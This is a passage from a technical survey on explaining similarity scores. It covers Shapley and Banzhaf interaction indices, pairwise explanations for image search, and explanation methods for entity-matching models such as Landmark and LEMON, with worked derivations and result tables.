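Tsai and colleagues also compared how many model runs each method needed to estimate pair credits for a film-review classifier on 15-word texts. Faith-Shap needed about 890 runs to bring the mean squared error below 0.001, the Shapley-Taylor index 2,800 and the Shapley interaction index 4,000. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random orders, so part of the difference may come from the estimation method. Hamilton and colleagues had already devised a regression for the Shapley-Taylor index in 2021.

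### Banzhaf interactions

The Banzhaf interaction index is the unweighted average of a pair's second differences over all masks of the other features. It satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a version of the recursive axiom, but not efficiency. It instead satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's interaction with a third feature equals the sum of the original two features' interactions with it.

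This property is useful when the features are superpixels, whose boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the segmentation cuts the sausage region in two and the score needs both halves. The Banzhaf interaction of "hot" with each half is 1/4, which adds up to 1/2, the same as for the whole region. The Shapley interaction index gives each half 1/3, so cutting the region raises its total from 1/2 to 2/3.

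The same pair credits come from a least-squares fit with a constant, a slope for each feature and a term for each pair, if all masks count equally. Tsai and colleagues call the full set of coefficients Faith-Banzhaf. For the "hot dog" score, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ record whether the mask keeps each feature. The error of the best fit is the part of z₁z₂z₃ that no smaller term can capture:

$$\left(z_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(z_2-\tfrac12\right)\left(z_3-\tfrac12\right)$$

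Multiplying this out and subtracting it from z₁z₂z₃ leaves the fit, which has a coefficient of 1/2 for each pair, −1/4 for each feature and a constant of 1/8. For the full input, the fit predicts 3/2 − 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 instead of 1.

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) generalises this to masks that keep each feature i independently with probability p_i. The weighted Banzhaf interaction of a pair is its mean second difference over such masks. If the masks have equal weight and the fit has no penalty, the entry M_ij of LIME's bilinear surrogate estimates the same quantity as this extension of SHAP.

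Marichal and Mathonet show that the weighted index is symmetric only if all features have the same p. An explainer that keeps words more often than image patches is therefore not symmetric. The index is 2-efficient only if p is 1/2. Baniecki and colleagues use the weighted index to explain CLIP, with the same p for both inputs.

### What each explanation predicts

The credits can also serve as a surrogate: for any mask, one adds up the constant and the credits of all the features and pairs it keeps. For the "hot dog" score, this gives:

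| Explanation | Pair | Feature | None kept (true 0) | One kept (true 0) | Two kept (true 0) | All kept (true 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

The Shapley-Taylor index is exact except when the mask keeps two features. Faith-Shap spreads the error over more masks and halves the total squared error, from 1/3 to 1/6. Faith-Banzhaf lowers it to 1/8 by also allowing errors on the empty and full masks. The Shapley interaction index was not designed to be added up this way.

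A query-by-item table leaves out some of this credit. It includes the two pairs that join a word to the region, but omits the pair "hot" and "dog", which is within the query, and the single features. Under the Shapley-Taylor index, the table shows 1/3 for each word and accounts for only 2/3 of the score. Under Faith-Shap, its two entries add up to 1, but only because the omitted 1/2 for the pair of words happens to cancel the omitted −1/6 for each of the three features. An explanation should report the total credit for within-input pairs and single features next to the table.

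Hamilton and colleagues point out that one can also share dividends among only the pairs of interest. The dividend of 1 would then be split equally between the two cross-input pairs, 1/2 each, and the table would be complete. This gives up symmetry, because all three features play the same role in the score but the region gets twice as much credit in the table as each word. Dividends among features of a single input would still have to be recorded separately.

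### One curve behind all the indices

Owen's multilinear extension shows how the indices are related. It extends the score from masks to probabilities:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1-x_i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} a(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i$$

This is the mean score over random masks that keep each feature i independently with probability x_i. Its derivative with respect to x_i and x_j is the pair's mean second difference over those masks. Setting all the probabilities to the same value t gives a curve for each pair:

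$$D_{ij}(t) = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} a(T)\, t^{|T|-2}$$

The curve equals the pair's own dividend at t = 0, where all other features are hidden, and by t = 1 they are all visible. The weighted Banzhaf interaction is the curve's value at t = p. The other indices average the curve with different weights, which determine how much of a larger set's dividend goes to each pair inside it.

| Index | Weight on D(t) | Share per pair, set of 3 | Set of 4 | Set of 10 |
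|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − t) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Faith-Shap | 6t(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | all at t = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | all at t = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The first two weights follow from supposing that each feature arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so that it has arrived by time t with probability t. In the Shapley interaction index, the glued pair arrives at one such time, so the second difference is averaged evenly over t. The Shapley-Taylor index takes the second difference when the first member of the pair arrives, so its weight is 2(1 − t), the density of the earlier of two random times. Tsai and colleagues derive the Faith-Shap weight, which is greatest at t = 1/2.

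The average t is 1/3 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 1/2 for the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap. The Shapley-Taylor index therefore measures a match mainly on heavily masked inputs. The weighted Banzhaf index with a high p would measure it close to the original pair, but that index does not satisfy efficiency.

In the capped model, the curve for "dog" and the dog region is 0.5 − t². The Shapley interaction index is 0.17, Faith-Shap 0.20 and Shapley-Taylor 0.33. The weighted Banzhaf interaction is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and −0.31 at p = 0.9, the same values the bilinear fit gave. All five numbers correctly describe the same model. They differ because the two features match when little else is visible but become redundant when the rest of the picture is there.

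The curve also helps explain a disputed example, in which a score is 1 if the mask keeps at least two of three features. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a flaw because the score seems to be all interaction. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. Marichal and Mathonet calculate that a pair's weighted Banzhaf interaction is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of keeping the third feature. Without the third feature, the score is 1 only if the mask keeps both features in the pair, and with it, either one is enough. The Shapley interaction index weights these opposite effects equally, so its value of 0 is correct but doesn't show them. The Shapley-Taylor index is positive because it gives more weight to the case without the third feature. Plotting D(t) for the few strongest pairs would show both effects.

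Choosing another index does not avoid this problem. According to *SHAP-IQ* (2023), every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom is a weighted sum of second differences, with weights that can depend only on how many other features the mask keeps. For differentiable models, *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) applies integrated gradients twice to get pair credits that add up to the change in score.

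### When the indices agree

If no set of three or more features has a dividend, D(t) is constant and equal to the pair's dividend. Every average of D(t) is then the same, so every index gives the pair its dividend. The indices still differ in the credit they give single features, because the Shapley interaction index gives each feature its Shapley value, which includes half the dividend of each pair that includes the feature.

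A dot product of averaged features has this form. Suppose the query has m feature vectors x_i, the item has n feature vectors y_j, and the masks replace hidden vectors with baselines r_i and s_j. The score is the dot product of the two averages, which is a sum over all cross-input pairs, and the dividend of a pair is

$$\frac{1}{mn}\,(x_i - r_i)\cdot(y_j - s_j)$$

Hamilton and colleagues prove this formula for the Shapley-Taylor index on image features, and it holds for the other indices too by the argument above. Pairs of features from the same input get no credit. With baselines of zero, single features also get no credit, and the table of dot products x_i · y_j, divided by mn, is the complete explanation. Computing the table takes one run of each encoder.

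The formula applies only if the explainer masks the vectors that the model averages, rather than the words or pixels that go into the encoder. In most encoders, each of these vectors depends on many parts of the input, so masking the input gives the encoded query dividends of its own, which are vectors. For example, the vector for "hot dog" differs from the sum of what "hot" and "dog" contribute separately, and the dot product of that difference with the contribution of the sausage region is a dividend for three features. In general, a dividend for k words combines with one for l regions to make a dividend for k + l features. The indices then differ even though the final step is a plain dot product.

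Transforming the score has a similar effect. Applying a cap, a sigmoid or an exponential can create dividends for large sets of features from a score that had none. Swift and colleagues explained the logarithm of predicted risk because taking the exponential would have introduced interactions that the model had not learned.

Many dual encoders, including CLIP, use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Hamilton and colleagues note that their formula no longer holds for this score. The lengths depend on all the features that the mask keeps, so every feature affects every match. Suppose "dog" and the dog region both have the vector (1, 0), and "ball" and the ball region both have (0, 1). Masked features contribute zero, and the score is 0 if either input is fully masked. "Dog" and the dog region alone have a cosine of 1. Adding "ball" to the query lowers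 it to 0.71, because the query vector then points halfway between the two objects' vectors. Adding the ball region to the image raises it back to 1.

| Index | "Dog" and dog region | "Dog" and ball region | "Dog" and "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any index, dot product of sums | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index, cosine | 0.76 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Shapley-Taylor, cosine | 0.83 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
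| Faith-Shap, cosine | 0.76 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.5, cosine | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9, cosine | 0.61 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

The vectors for "dog" and the ball region are unrelated, so their negative entry doesn't indicate a contradiction between them. The two words of the query get the same negative number. A negative match under cosine similarity is therefore meaningful only when compared with the entries for features known to be unrelated.

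One way around this is to hold both lengths fixed at their values for the full pair. The score is then bilinear again. Each correct match gets 0.5 and every other pair gets 0. The credits still add up to the full cosine of 1, but they are based on masked scores that the model would not give.

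## Image search: matching regions of a query image to regions of a result

In reverse image search, the query and the results are images, and a dual encoder scores each query-result pair. Hamilton and colleagues explained these scores by extending LIME and SHAP to pairs of image regions, and compared the two methods on the same networks.

Earlier methods mostly drew heat maps that assigned one number to each location in an image. SBSM (similarity-based saliency maps), from 2019, slides a blank square over the result and records how far the similarity falls at each position. SANE, from 2020, adds an attribute to the map, such as a colour or pattern that helps explain the match. *Visual Similarity Attention*, for networks trained on pairs or triplets of images, uses gradients instead of masks. CorrRISE, a later method for face recognition, hides random parts of the photographs and correlates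 each pixel's visibility with the score.

Hiding one part of an image at a time misses redundant evidence. Suppose a result shows two guitars and either is enough for the full score. Covering one guitar with a square leaves the score unchanged, so SBSM assigns no importance to either. The Shapley value gives each guitar half the credit, because each is equally likely to be added first in a random order.

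Sliding a second square over the query is not enough to show which regions match. Applied to two pictures, the earlier model would match dog with dog and ball with ball, for a score of 2. Hiding both dogs lowers the score by 1, but hiding the query's dog and the result's ball lowers it by 2 because it breaks both matches. The pair that does not match therefore produces the larger drop. The second difference corrects this by adding the drops from hiding each region alone, then subtracting the drop from hiding both. Hiding any one region lowers the score by 1, so the second difference is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the two dogs and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the dog and the ball.

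### Masking one picture or both

Hamilton and colleagues apply both value functions introduced earlier. v₁ masks only the result and produces a heat map on it. Because v₂ masks both images, its explanation is a table with a row for each query region and a column for each result region. A user can pick a query region and display its row as a heat map on the result.

The baseline in v₂ needs care when both inputs are pictures. If the explainer replaces every hidden region with the same grey, the fully masked query and result are identical, and their cosine similarity is 1. For a pair that scores 0.8, the explainer then divides 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 among the regions, as if their contents made the pictures less alike. Blurring each picture separately keeps the masked versions different, although they may still be quite similar. v₁ avoids this problem because it leaves the query whole.

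### The closed form for averaged features

Many image networks produce a grid of vectors, one for each location, and average them into a single vector for the whole picture. The pair credits given earlier for a dot product of two averages therefore apply, and they are easy to derive. Let x_i and y_j again be the m query vectors and n result vectors, with baselines r_i and s_j. If z_i and w_j are 1 for kept vectors and 0 for hidden ones, the score of any mask is

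$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\,[\,r_i + z_i(x_i - r_i)\,]\cdot[\,s_j + w_j(y_j - s_j)\,]$$

After multiplying out the brackets, no term involves more than two features, and the coefficient of z_i w_j is the pair's credit:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{mn}\,(x_i - r_i)\cdot(y_j - s_j)$$

The credit is large when the two vectors differ from their baselines in the same direction. The single-feature terms are zero if both baselines average to zero. Otherwise, result region j also gets its own credit, the dot product of the query's average baseline with y_j − s_j, divided by n.

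Hamilton and colleagues also give the closed form for v₁. With the query's average vector written as x̄, the Shapley value of result region j is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar{x}\cdot(y_j - s_j)$$

With a baseline of zero, this has the same form as class activation mapping (CAM), an older technique for image classifiers. CAM takes the dot product of each location's vector with the classifier's learned weights for a class, and here the query's vector replaces those weights. The value φ_j also equals the sum of column j of the pair table plus the region's own credit in v₂, so the heat map summarizes the table.

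For a network with a 7 × 7 grid, the table has 49 × 49 = 2,401 entries. Each entry refers to a pair of grid locations, one in each image, so finding out which pixels matter still requires masking the images.

### Explaining why one result beat another

In the guitar-player example, using the second-best result's vectors as the baseline moved the credit from the guitar to the player. By the closed form, the credits under v₁ then add up to the top result's score minus the second-best result's score. Whatever the two results have in common raises both scores equally, so it cancels from the total.

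The effect on individual regions is less simple. Suppose the query has two regions, a guitar with the vector (1, 0) and a player with the vector (0, 1). The winner shows the same two things and scores 0.5. The runner-up shows a guitar and a blank wall with the vector (0, 0), and scores 0.25. The query's baseline is zero. The pair credits then depend on how the explainer lines up the runner-up with the winner:

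| Baseline for the result | Guitar with guitar | Guitar with player | Player with guitar | Player with player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Runner-up, guitar in the same place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Runner-up, guitar in the other place | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Runner-up's average vector everywhere | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

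Each column heading names the query's region first. If the winner's and runner-up's guitars are in the same place, their contributions cancel and all the credit goes to the player. If the runner-up's guitar is in the same place as the winner's player, a heat map on the winner gives the guitar region 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 and the player region −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, so it credits the guitar instead of the player. With the average vector as the baseline, the two regions get 0.125 each.

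Adding up the credits for each query region avoids this problem. In every version with the runner-up as the baseline, the query's guitar has a total of 0 and its player a total of 0.25. With a baseline of zero for the query, the total for query region i is always x_i · (ȳ − ȳ′)/m, where ȳ and ȳ′ are the average vectors of the winner and the runner-up, so it doesn't depend on where things are in either result. To see which part of the query decided the ranking, one should therefore draw the heat map on the query.

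### Second-order LIME

The closed form needs access to the network's vectors and a plain dot product. For other networks, Hamilton and colleagues' second-order LIME masks regions of both pictures at random and fits a surrogate g with pair terms. It minimises

$$\sum_k e^{-\left(\|x - x_k\|^2 + \|y - y_k\|^2\right)/\sigma^2}\,\bigl[d(x_k, y_k) - g(z_k, w_k)\bigr]^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

where x_k and y_k are the k-th masked pictures, z_k and w_k are their masks, and θ contains the coefficients of the surrogate. The exponential is the locality weight, σ sets how quickly it falls, and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

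Each mask's weight depends on how similar the masked image is to the original. If the baseline is a blur, hiding a patch of even sky barely lowers the weight, while hiding a detailed patch of the same size lowers it a lot. The fit therefore gives more weight to masks that hide plain areas than to masks that hide detailed ones, even if they hide the same number of superpixels.

This fit doesn't force the credits to add up to the score. The L1 penalty also pulls every coefficient towards zero. If a score of 1 comes from 20 matches worth 0.05 each, and the penalty reduces each by 0.01, the credits add up to only 0.8. The order of the matches is unchanged, so a heat map with rescaled colours would look the same.

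### The Shapley-Taylor kernel

Hamilton and colleagues' second-order KernelSHAP fits a constant, a slope for each feature and a term for every pair, including pairs within one picture. It has no penalty and weights the masks differently. For n features in total, a mask that keeps the set S has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\binom{|S|}{2}\,(n-|S|)}$$

The only change from KernelSHAP's formula is that the number of kept pairs replaces the number of kept features. A mask that keeps one feature or none keeps no pairs, so its weight is infinite. The full mask, which keeps every feature, also has infinite weight.

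An infinite weight acts as a hard constraint, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on all these masks. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes how KernelSHAP instead uses a very large finite weight, which leaves a small error. Another option is to build in the constraints directly, by setting the constant to the score of the fully masked pair and each slope to the change in score when the mask keeps only that feature. With 50 superpixels in each picture, finding these values takes 101 model runs. The score of the unmasked pair then fixes the sum of the pair terms, and the regression only has to divide that sum among them.

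The constraints can also hide the output of teams of intermediate size. In a second version of their example, Tsai and colleagues use eleven workers and raise the friction loss for each pair from 0.1 to 0.2. A single worker still achieves nothing, and the full team's output is 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The constraints therefore set the constant, every slope and the sum of the pair terms to zero. Because all pairs are alike, every credit is zero, although a team of five or six produces 3. Their own index, Faith-Shap, gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.19.

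### Checking the kernel

Consider four features A, B, C and D and a score that is 1 if the mask keeps A, B and C, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index should give 1/3 to each pair among A, B and C and 0 to each pair that includes D. The constraints set the constant and the slopes to zero, so only the pair terms remain. Let b be the term for each pair among A, B and C, and e the term for each pair that includes D. There are three pairs of each kind, and the score is 1 when the mask keeps all four features, so 3b + 3e = 1 and b = 1/3 − e.

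Only masks that keep two or three features remain, and the kernel gives both kinds a weight of 1/4. The squared errors are:

| Kept features | Number of masks | True score | Surrogate | Squared error of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of A, B, C | 3 | 0 | b | (1/3 − e)² |
| D and one other | 3 | 0 | e | e² |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 3b | 9e² |
| D and two others | 3 | 0 | b + 2e | (1/3 + e)² |

They add up to 2/3 + 18e², which is smallest at e = 0. The fit therefore returns 1/3 and 0, as it should. KernelSHAP's ordinary kernel would produce a different result because it gives masks that keep three of the four features twice the weight of masks that keep two. Under the same constraints, each pair with D would get a credit of −1/30, although D never affects the score.

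Hamilton and colleagues support their kernel with plots that show the estimates converging, but they give no proof. The kernel is exact for any number of features, which can be proved as follows. The fit is linear in the scores, and every score is a weighted sum, with the dividends as weights, of simple scores that are 1 if the mask keeps all t features of some set T and 0 otherwise. It is therefore enough to consider these simple scores. The surrogate fits them perfectly if t is at most 2. For larger t, only the pair terms are free, and their sum is fixed at 1. The best fit is the one for which the weighted errors over all masks that keep a given pair add up to the same number for every pair, because otherwise moving some credit from one pair to another would lower the total squared error.

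To calculate that number, take the masks that keep a given pair and hide m of the other n − 2 features. Their total weight is 2/(nm). Now choose any k of the other features. If one multiplies the probability that a random set of m hidden features includes at least one of these k by 1/m, and adds up the results over all m, the sum is

$$H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

Suppose first that neither member of the given pair is in T. The true score drops from 1 to 0 if the mask hides any of t features, which contributes −H_t to the sum of errors. The Shapley-Taylor surrogate divides the 1 equally among the pairs inside T, and each of those shares disappears if the mask hides either of two features, which contributes +H_2 = 3/2. The weighted errors therefore add up to

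$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac32 - H_t\right)$$

If one member of the given pair is in T, a mask that keeps the pair can hide only t − 1 features of T, so the first contribution rises by 1/t to −H_{t−1}. Some of the shares now depend on only one feature that the mask can hide, which lowers the second contribution from 3/2 to 3/2 − 1/t and cancels the rise. The changes also cancel if both members are in T, where each change is 1/t + 1/(t − 1). The sum is the same for every pair, so the Shapley-Taylor index is the best fit.

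This result qualifies the statement in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) that Faith-Shap is the only index that satisfies the Shapley axioms and solves a single weighted least-squares problem, because the Shapley-Taylor index also solves such a problem. Tsai and colleagues' theorem still holds. It covers only fits whose weights are finite on every mask except the empty and full ones, and this kernel also has infinite weights on masks that keep one feature. For the Shapley interaction index, *KernelSHAP-IQ* proves a regression form for pairs and gives tested conjectures for larger sets.

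### What the regression saves

The usual way to estimate the Shapley-Taylor index is to put the features in a random ordering and compute each pair's second difference on the set of features that precede both members. With 100 features, one ordering takes 5,051 model runs, even if the explainer reuses every score it can, and yields only one second difference per pair. At that rate, 20,000 runs are not quite enough for four orderings. By contrast, each score in a regression helps to estimate all the pairs that the mask keeps. Hamilton and colleagues found that their kernel needed orders of magnitude fewer runs to converge.

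*SHAP-IQ* later introduced a sampling method that also works for other interaction indices and has accuracy guarantees. It also estimates the variance, which is useful for judging how uncertain each credit is.

The kernel gives most of its weight to heavily masked pictures. With 100 features, 47% of its finite weight is on masks that keep only two features, and 75% is on masks that keep five or fewer. Masks that hide five or fewer get 2%. KernelSHAP's ordinary weights are symmetric, with 23% on masks that keep five or fewer features and 23% on masks that hide five or fewer. LIME's locality weights favour nearly intact pictures, so comparing the two methods is informative.

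### The comparison on photographs

Hamilton and colleagues tested their methods on Pascal VOC and MS COCO, two collections of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They used four networks, including MoCo v2, which was trained without labels to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same photograph. The masking methods divided each picture into 50 superpixels and used 20,000 samples, or about four samples for each of the 5,051 coefficients in a surrogate that includes every pair of superpixels.

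| Method (Pascal VOC) | Faithfulness with MoCo v2, higher is better | Efficiency error, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order LIME | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Second-order SHAP | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| SBSM | 0.69 | – |

The efficiency error is the gap between the sum of the credits and the change in score. LIME's error is larger, as expected from a fit with a penalty and no constraints. SHAP's is close to zero by design, so this column mostly confirms that the constraints worked. It doesn't show that SHAP divided the total among the right pairs.

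LIME and SHAP tie on faithfulness even though they weight the masks in nearly opposite ways. Their credits would differ a great deal if matches in these networks depended strongly on what else was visible, so the matches may be fairly stable. The faithfulness measure may also depend mainly on which regions rank highest, and the two methods may rank the same regions highest while giving them different amounts of credit. The results give no reason to prefer SHAP for users who only want to see the strongest matches, but it is the better choice for those who want to say that a match accounts for 30% of a score, because efficiency matters for that claim.

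All four networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how the methods would perform on current image encoders. The kernel and the closed form do not depend on the network's age.

### Keeping only the matched object

A direct way to check an explanation is to hide everything except the regions it credits most in both pictures and score the pair again. If the explanation matches a dog in one picture to a dog in the other, and the score stays high with only the dogs visible, the dogs are sufficient for the score. They may not be necessary, because the pictures might also share a distinctive red sofa that would produce the same score. Hiding only the dogs would test for this, since the score would stay high if they weren't necessary, so the two tests are best used together.

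Cosine similarity complicates the first test because hiding regions can raise the score. Suppose the query shows a dog on grass and the result shows a dog on snow. Suppose also that the vectors for dog, grass and snow are orthogonal and equal in length, and that each picture's vector is the average of its two parts. The full pictures have a cosine of 0.5. With only the dogs visible, the cosine is 1, because the grass and snow no longer make the averages differ. The remaining score is then 200% of the original, so it can't be read as the share of the score that the dogs explain.

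Keeping a set of regions also doesn't test which of them matched. If both pictures show a dog and a ball, keeping all four regions preserves the score whether the network matched dog with dog or dog with ball. Testing the pairing requires keeping one region from each picture at a time. After subtracting what each region adds by itself, the dog in one picture should score well with the dog in the other and poorly with the ball in the other.

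Another test uses the hand-drawn outlines in Pascal VOC and MS COCO to measure how much of the credited area lies inside the object that both photographs show. This measures agreement with people's idea of what should match. Suppose a network gives two photographs of cows a high similarity score because both show grass. A faithful explanation would highlight the grass and get a low overlap, while a program that outlined the cows without running the network would get a nearly perfect one. A high overlap is therefore good evidence that an explanation is faithful only if one already knows that the network relies on the object.

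The overlap is still useful for finding networks that behave unexpectedly. If an explanation has passed the masking tests but its overlap is low, the network probably matched something other than the object, such as the background.

The closed form provides a stricter test of the estimators. For a network that averages its location vectors and compares the averages with a plain dot product, one can mask those vectors, run second-order LIME and SHAP on the masked scores, and compare their pair credits with the exact table. Any difference is an estimator error, and the test requires no human judgement of the pictures.

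## Record matching: explaining each record with the other held fixed

Entity matching means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, a shop merging two product catalogues needs to find the products that appear in both. A matcher takes two records and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the shop might treat any score above 0.5 as a match. Explanations of these scores give credit to single words or to whole fields, such as product name or price. Most explanation methods have no pair terms. They mask one record while keeping the other whole, then do the reverse.

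Users often want an explanation because the matcher has made a mistake. *Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models* (2022) describes three pairs of matching records from Abt-Buy, a benchmark of product listings from two shops. Three neural matchers, DeepER, DeepMatcher and Ditto, each got one of the pairs wrong, although the records looked similar. DeepER scored its pair 0.01.

### Why masking both records fails

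Suppose two shops each list a "Belkin leather iPod case", and the matcher divides the number of words the records share by the number of distinct words in the two together. This measure is called Jaccard similarity, and here it is 4/4 = 1. The table shows what happens when an explainer hides "leather" and keeps the other words:

| "Leather" in the first record | "Leather" in the second record | Score |
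|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 4/4 = 1 |
| Hidden | Kept | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Kept | Hidden | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 3/3 = 1 |

Hiding "leather" in the first record lowers the score by 0.25 if the second record still has the word, but raises it by 0.25 if the word is already hidden there. If LIME keeps "leather" half the time in each record, the two effects cancel and both slopes are zero. This is worse than the linear fit to a pure match, which gave each feature a positive slope. If LIME leaves the second record intact, the slope for "leather" in the first is the correct 0.25.

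In *Using Landmarks for Explaining Entity Matching Models*, Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues call the last row of the table a "null" perturbation because the same word disappears from both records. Keeping more words makes such cases rarer. When the probability of keeping a word is 0.9, the slope for "leather" rises to 0.2.

### Why removing words explains little about a non-match

Now suppose the two Belkin cases are different models, A10 and B20, and the matcher, which relies on the model number, gives the pair a score of 0.02. Hiding a word can lower the score by at most 0.02, and hiding a model number doesn't raise it, because the records still have no number in common. Every word therefore gets a weight close to zero, even though the model numbers determined the score. A more useful explanation is that the score would be 0.95 if the model numbers matched.

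Most pairs that a matcher compares are non-matches. In the twelve datasets Baraldi and colleagues used, 9% to 24% of the pairs matched.

*Interpreting deep learning models for entity resolution* (Di Cicco, Firmani and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with Mojito, an adaptation of LIME. Mojito can drop words, as LIME does, or copy a whole field from one record into the other. Copying produces some altered pairs that match, so the surrogate has both matches and non-matches to learn from. In the Belkin example, copying the product name raises the score from 0.02 to 0.95.

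Mojito's drawback is that it divides the effect of copying a field equally among the field's words. If the name is "Belkin leather iPod case A10", each of the five words gets 0.93/5 ≈ 0.19. "Belkin" gets as much credit as "A10", although both records already contained "Belkin" and the matcher still rejected the pair.

### Landmark: one explanation for each record

Landmark (Baraldi et al., 2021) explains each record separately, word by word. It labels every word with the field it came from and keeps one record whole as the "landmark". LIME masks words only in the other record, and the matcher scores each altered version against the landmark. Landmark then repeats this with the records swapped.

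For a non-match, Landmark first adds the landmark's words to the record that LIME will alter. If an added word gets a positive weight, the record would have been a better match with that word in it.

*Landmark Explanation* (Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two Sony camera cases whose product codes are "lcjthcw" and "lcs-csl". Without the added words, no word stands out in either explanation. With them, the explanation of the first record shows that "case" counts towards a match and the record's own code counts against one. The other product's code, now among the added words, counts towards a match, so a reader can see that the differing codes are the obstacle to a match.

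The 2021 experiments explained up to 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs from each of the twelve datasets. The matcher was a logistic regression on the similarity of corresponding fields. In one test, Baraldi and colleagues hid a random quarter of the words and compared the surrogate's prediction with the matcher's score. In another, they removed every word that counted against a match and checked whether the answer changed. The table averages their results over the datasets:

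| Method | Prediction error, matches | Prediction error, non-matches | Non-matches whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, both records masked | 0.17 | 0.16 | 17% |
| Mojito, copying fields | – | 0.45 | 1% |
| Landmark | 0.12 | 0.12 | 22% |
| Landmark with added words | 0.15 | 0.13 | 61% |

Keeping one record whole lowered the prediction error for both kinds of pair. Adding words did not lower it further, but made it far easier to turn a non-match into a match.

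Both gains are probably smaller in general than they look here. The matcher compared the three-letter sequences in each field by Jaccard similarity, and masking both records works worst for this kind of score. The last test also favours added words, because removing the words that conflict with the landmark leaves a record that is largely a copy of it. Ten of the twelve figures behind the 61% match those for a different measure in the same paper to three decimals, so one of the two columns may contain a copying error.

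### LEMON: how two records could have matched

LEMON also explains each record with the other held fixed, which it calls dual explanations. It adds a second number for each word, the attribution potential, and chooses the size of the units automatically. For each record in turn, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the record into units, which may be words, groups of words or whole fields.
2. Make many altered versions of the pair. Some hide units of the record, and others give a unit a match in the other record.
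3. Score every version and fit LIME's weighted linear surrogate.
4. Report two numbers for each unit. The attribution shows what the unit contributes now, and the attribution potential shows what it could contribute if the other record matched it.
5. If the units are too small to affect the score, use larger ones.

In the Belkin example, "A10" has an attribution of about 0 and a potential of about 0.93. "Belkin" has no such potential because the other record already contains it. LEMON thus reports attribution and potential separately, while Landmark combines them in one list of original and added words.

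Step 5 is needed because matchers differ in how sensitive they are. Suppose a matcher scores a pair 0.99 until at least three words of the product name are missing. Always hiding single words would produce weights near zero here, even though hiding the whole name changes the answer. Always hiding whole fields would lose useful detail for a matcher that reacts to single words.

### What people could do with the explanations

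On public datasets, LEMON was more faithful to the matcher than earlier methods. Its user studies tested whether the explanations were also useful. Participants saw an explanation and then tried to construct a counterfactual, which here means a changed version of the pair that the matcher would classify the other way. The comparison was with a standard adaptation of LIME:

| Original answer | Success with adapted LIME | Success with LEMON |
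|---|---|---|
| Match | 54% | 64% |
| Non-match | 15% | 49% |

Breaking a match is fairly easy, since a participant can delete or change whatever looks important. To turn a non-match into a match, they have to know what to add, and LIME's weights don't cover missing words. Unsurprisingly, the gain was larger for non-matches (34 percentage points) than for matches (10 points).

These figures compare whole methods, so they don't separate the effects of LEMON's three changes. Attribution potential mainly concerns non-matches, which suggests that it accounts for much of the extra gain on non-matches, and that dual explanations and the choice of units account for most of the gain on matches. This is consistent with the Landmark results, where holding one record fixed made the surrogate more accurate, while adding the other record's words mainly helped to change the answer.

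The task also suits explanations of this kind because someone who edits one record leaves the other unchanged, which is the situation the weights describe. A task such as naming the word in the second record that "A10" conflicts with would have tested something else.

### Matchers built on language models

A user can prompt a large language model to match records and explain its decision at the same time. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares such self-explanations with LEMON and two other methods. The matchers were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B, and the ten datasets included new ones about fictional books and car parts that the models could not have seen in training.

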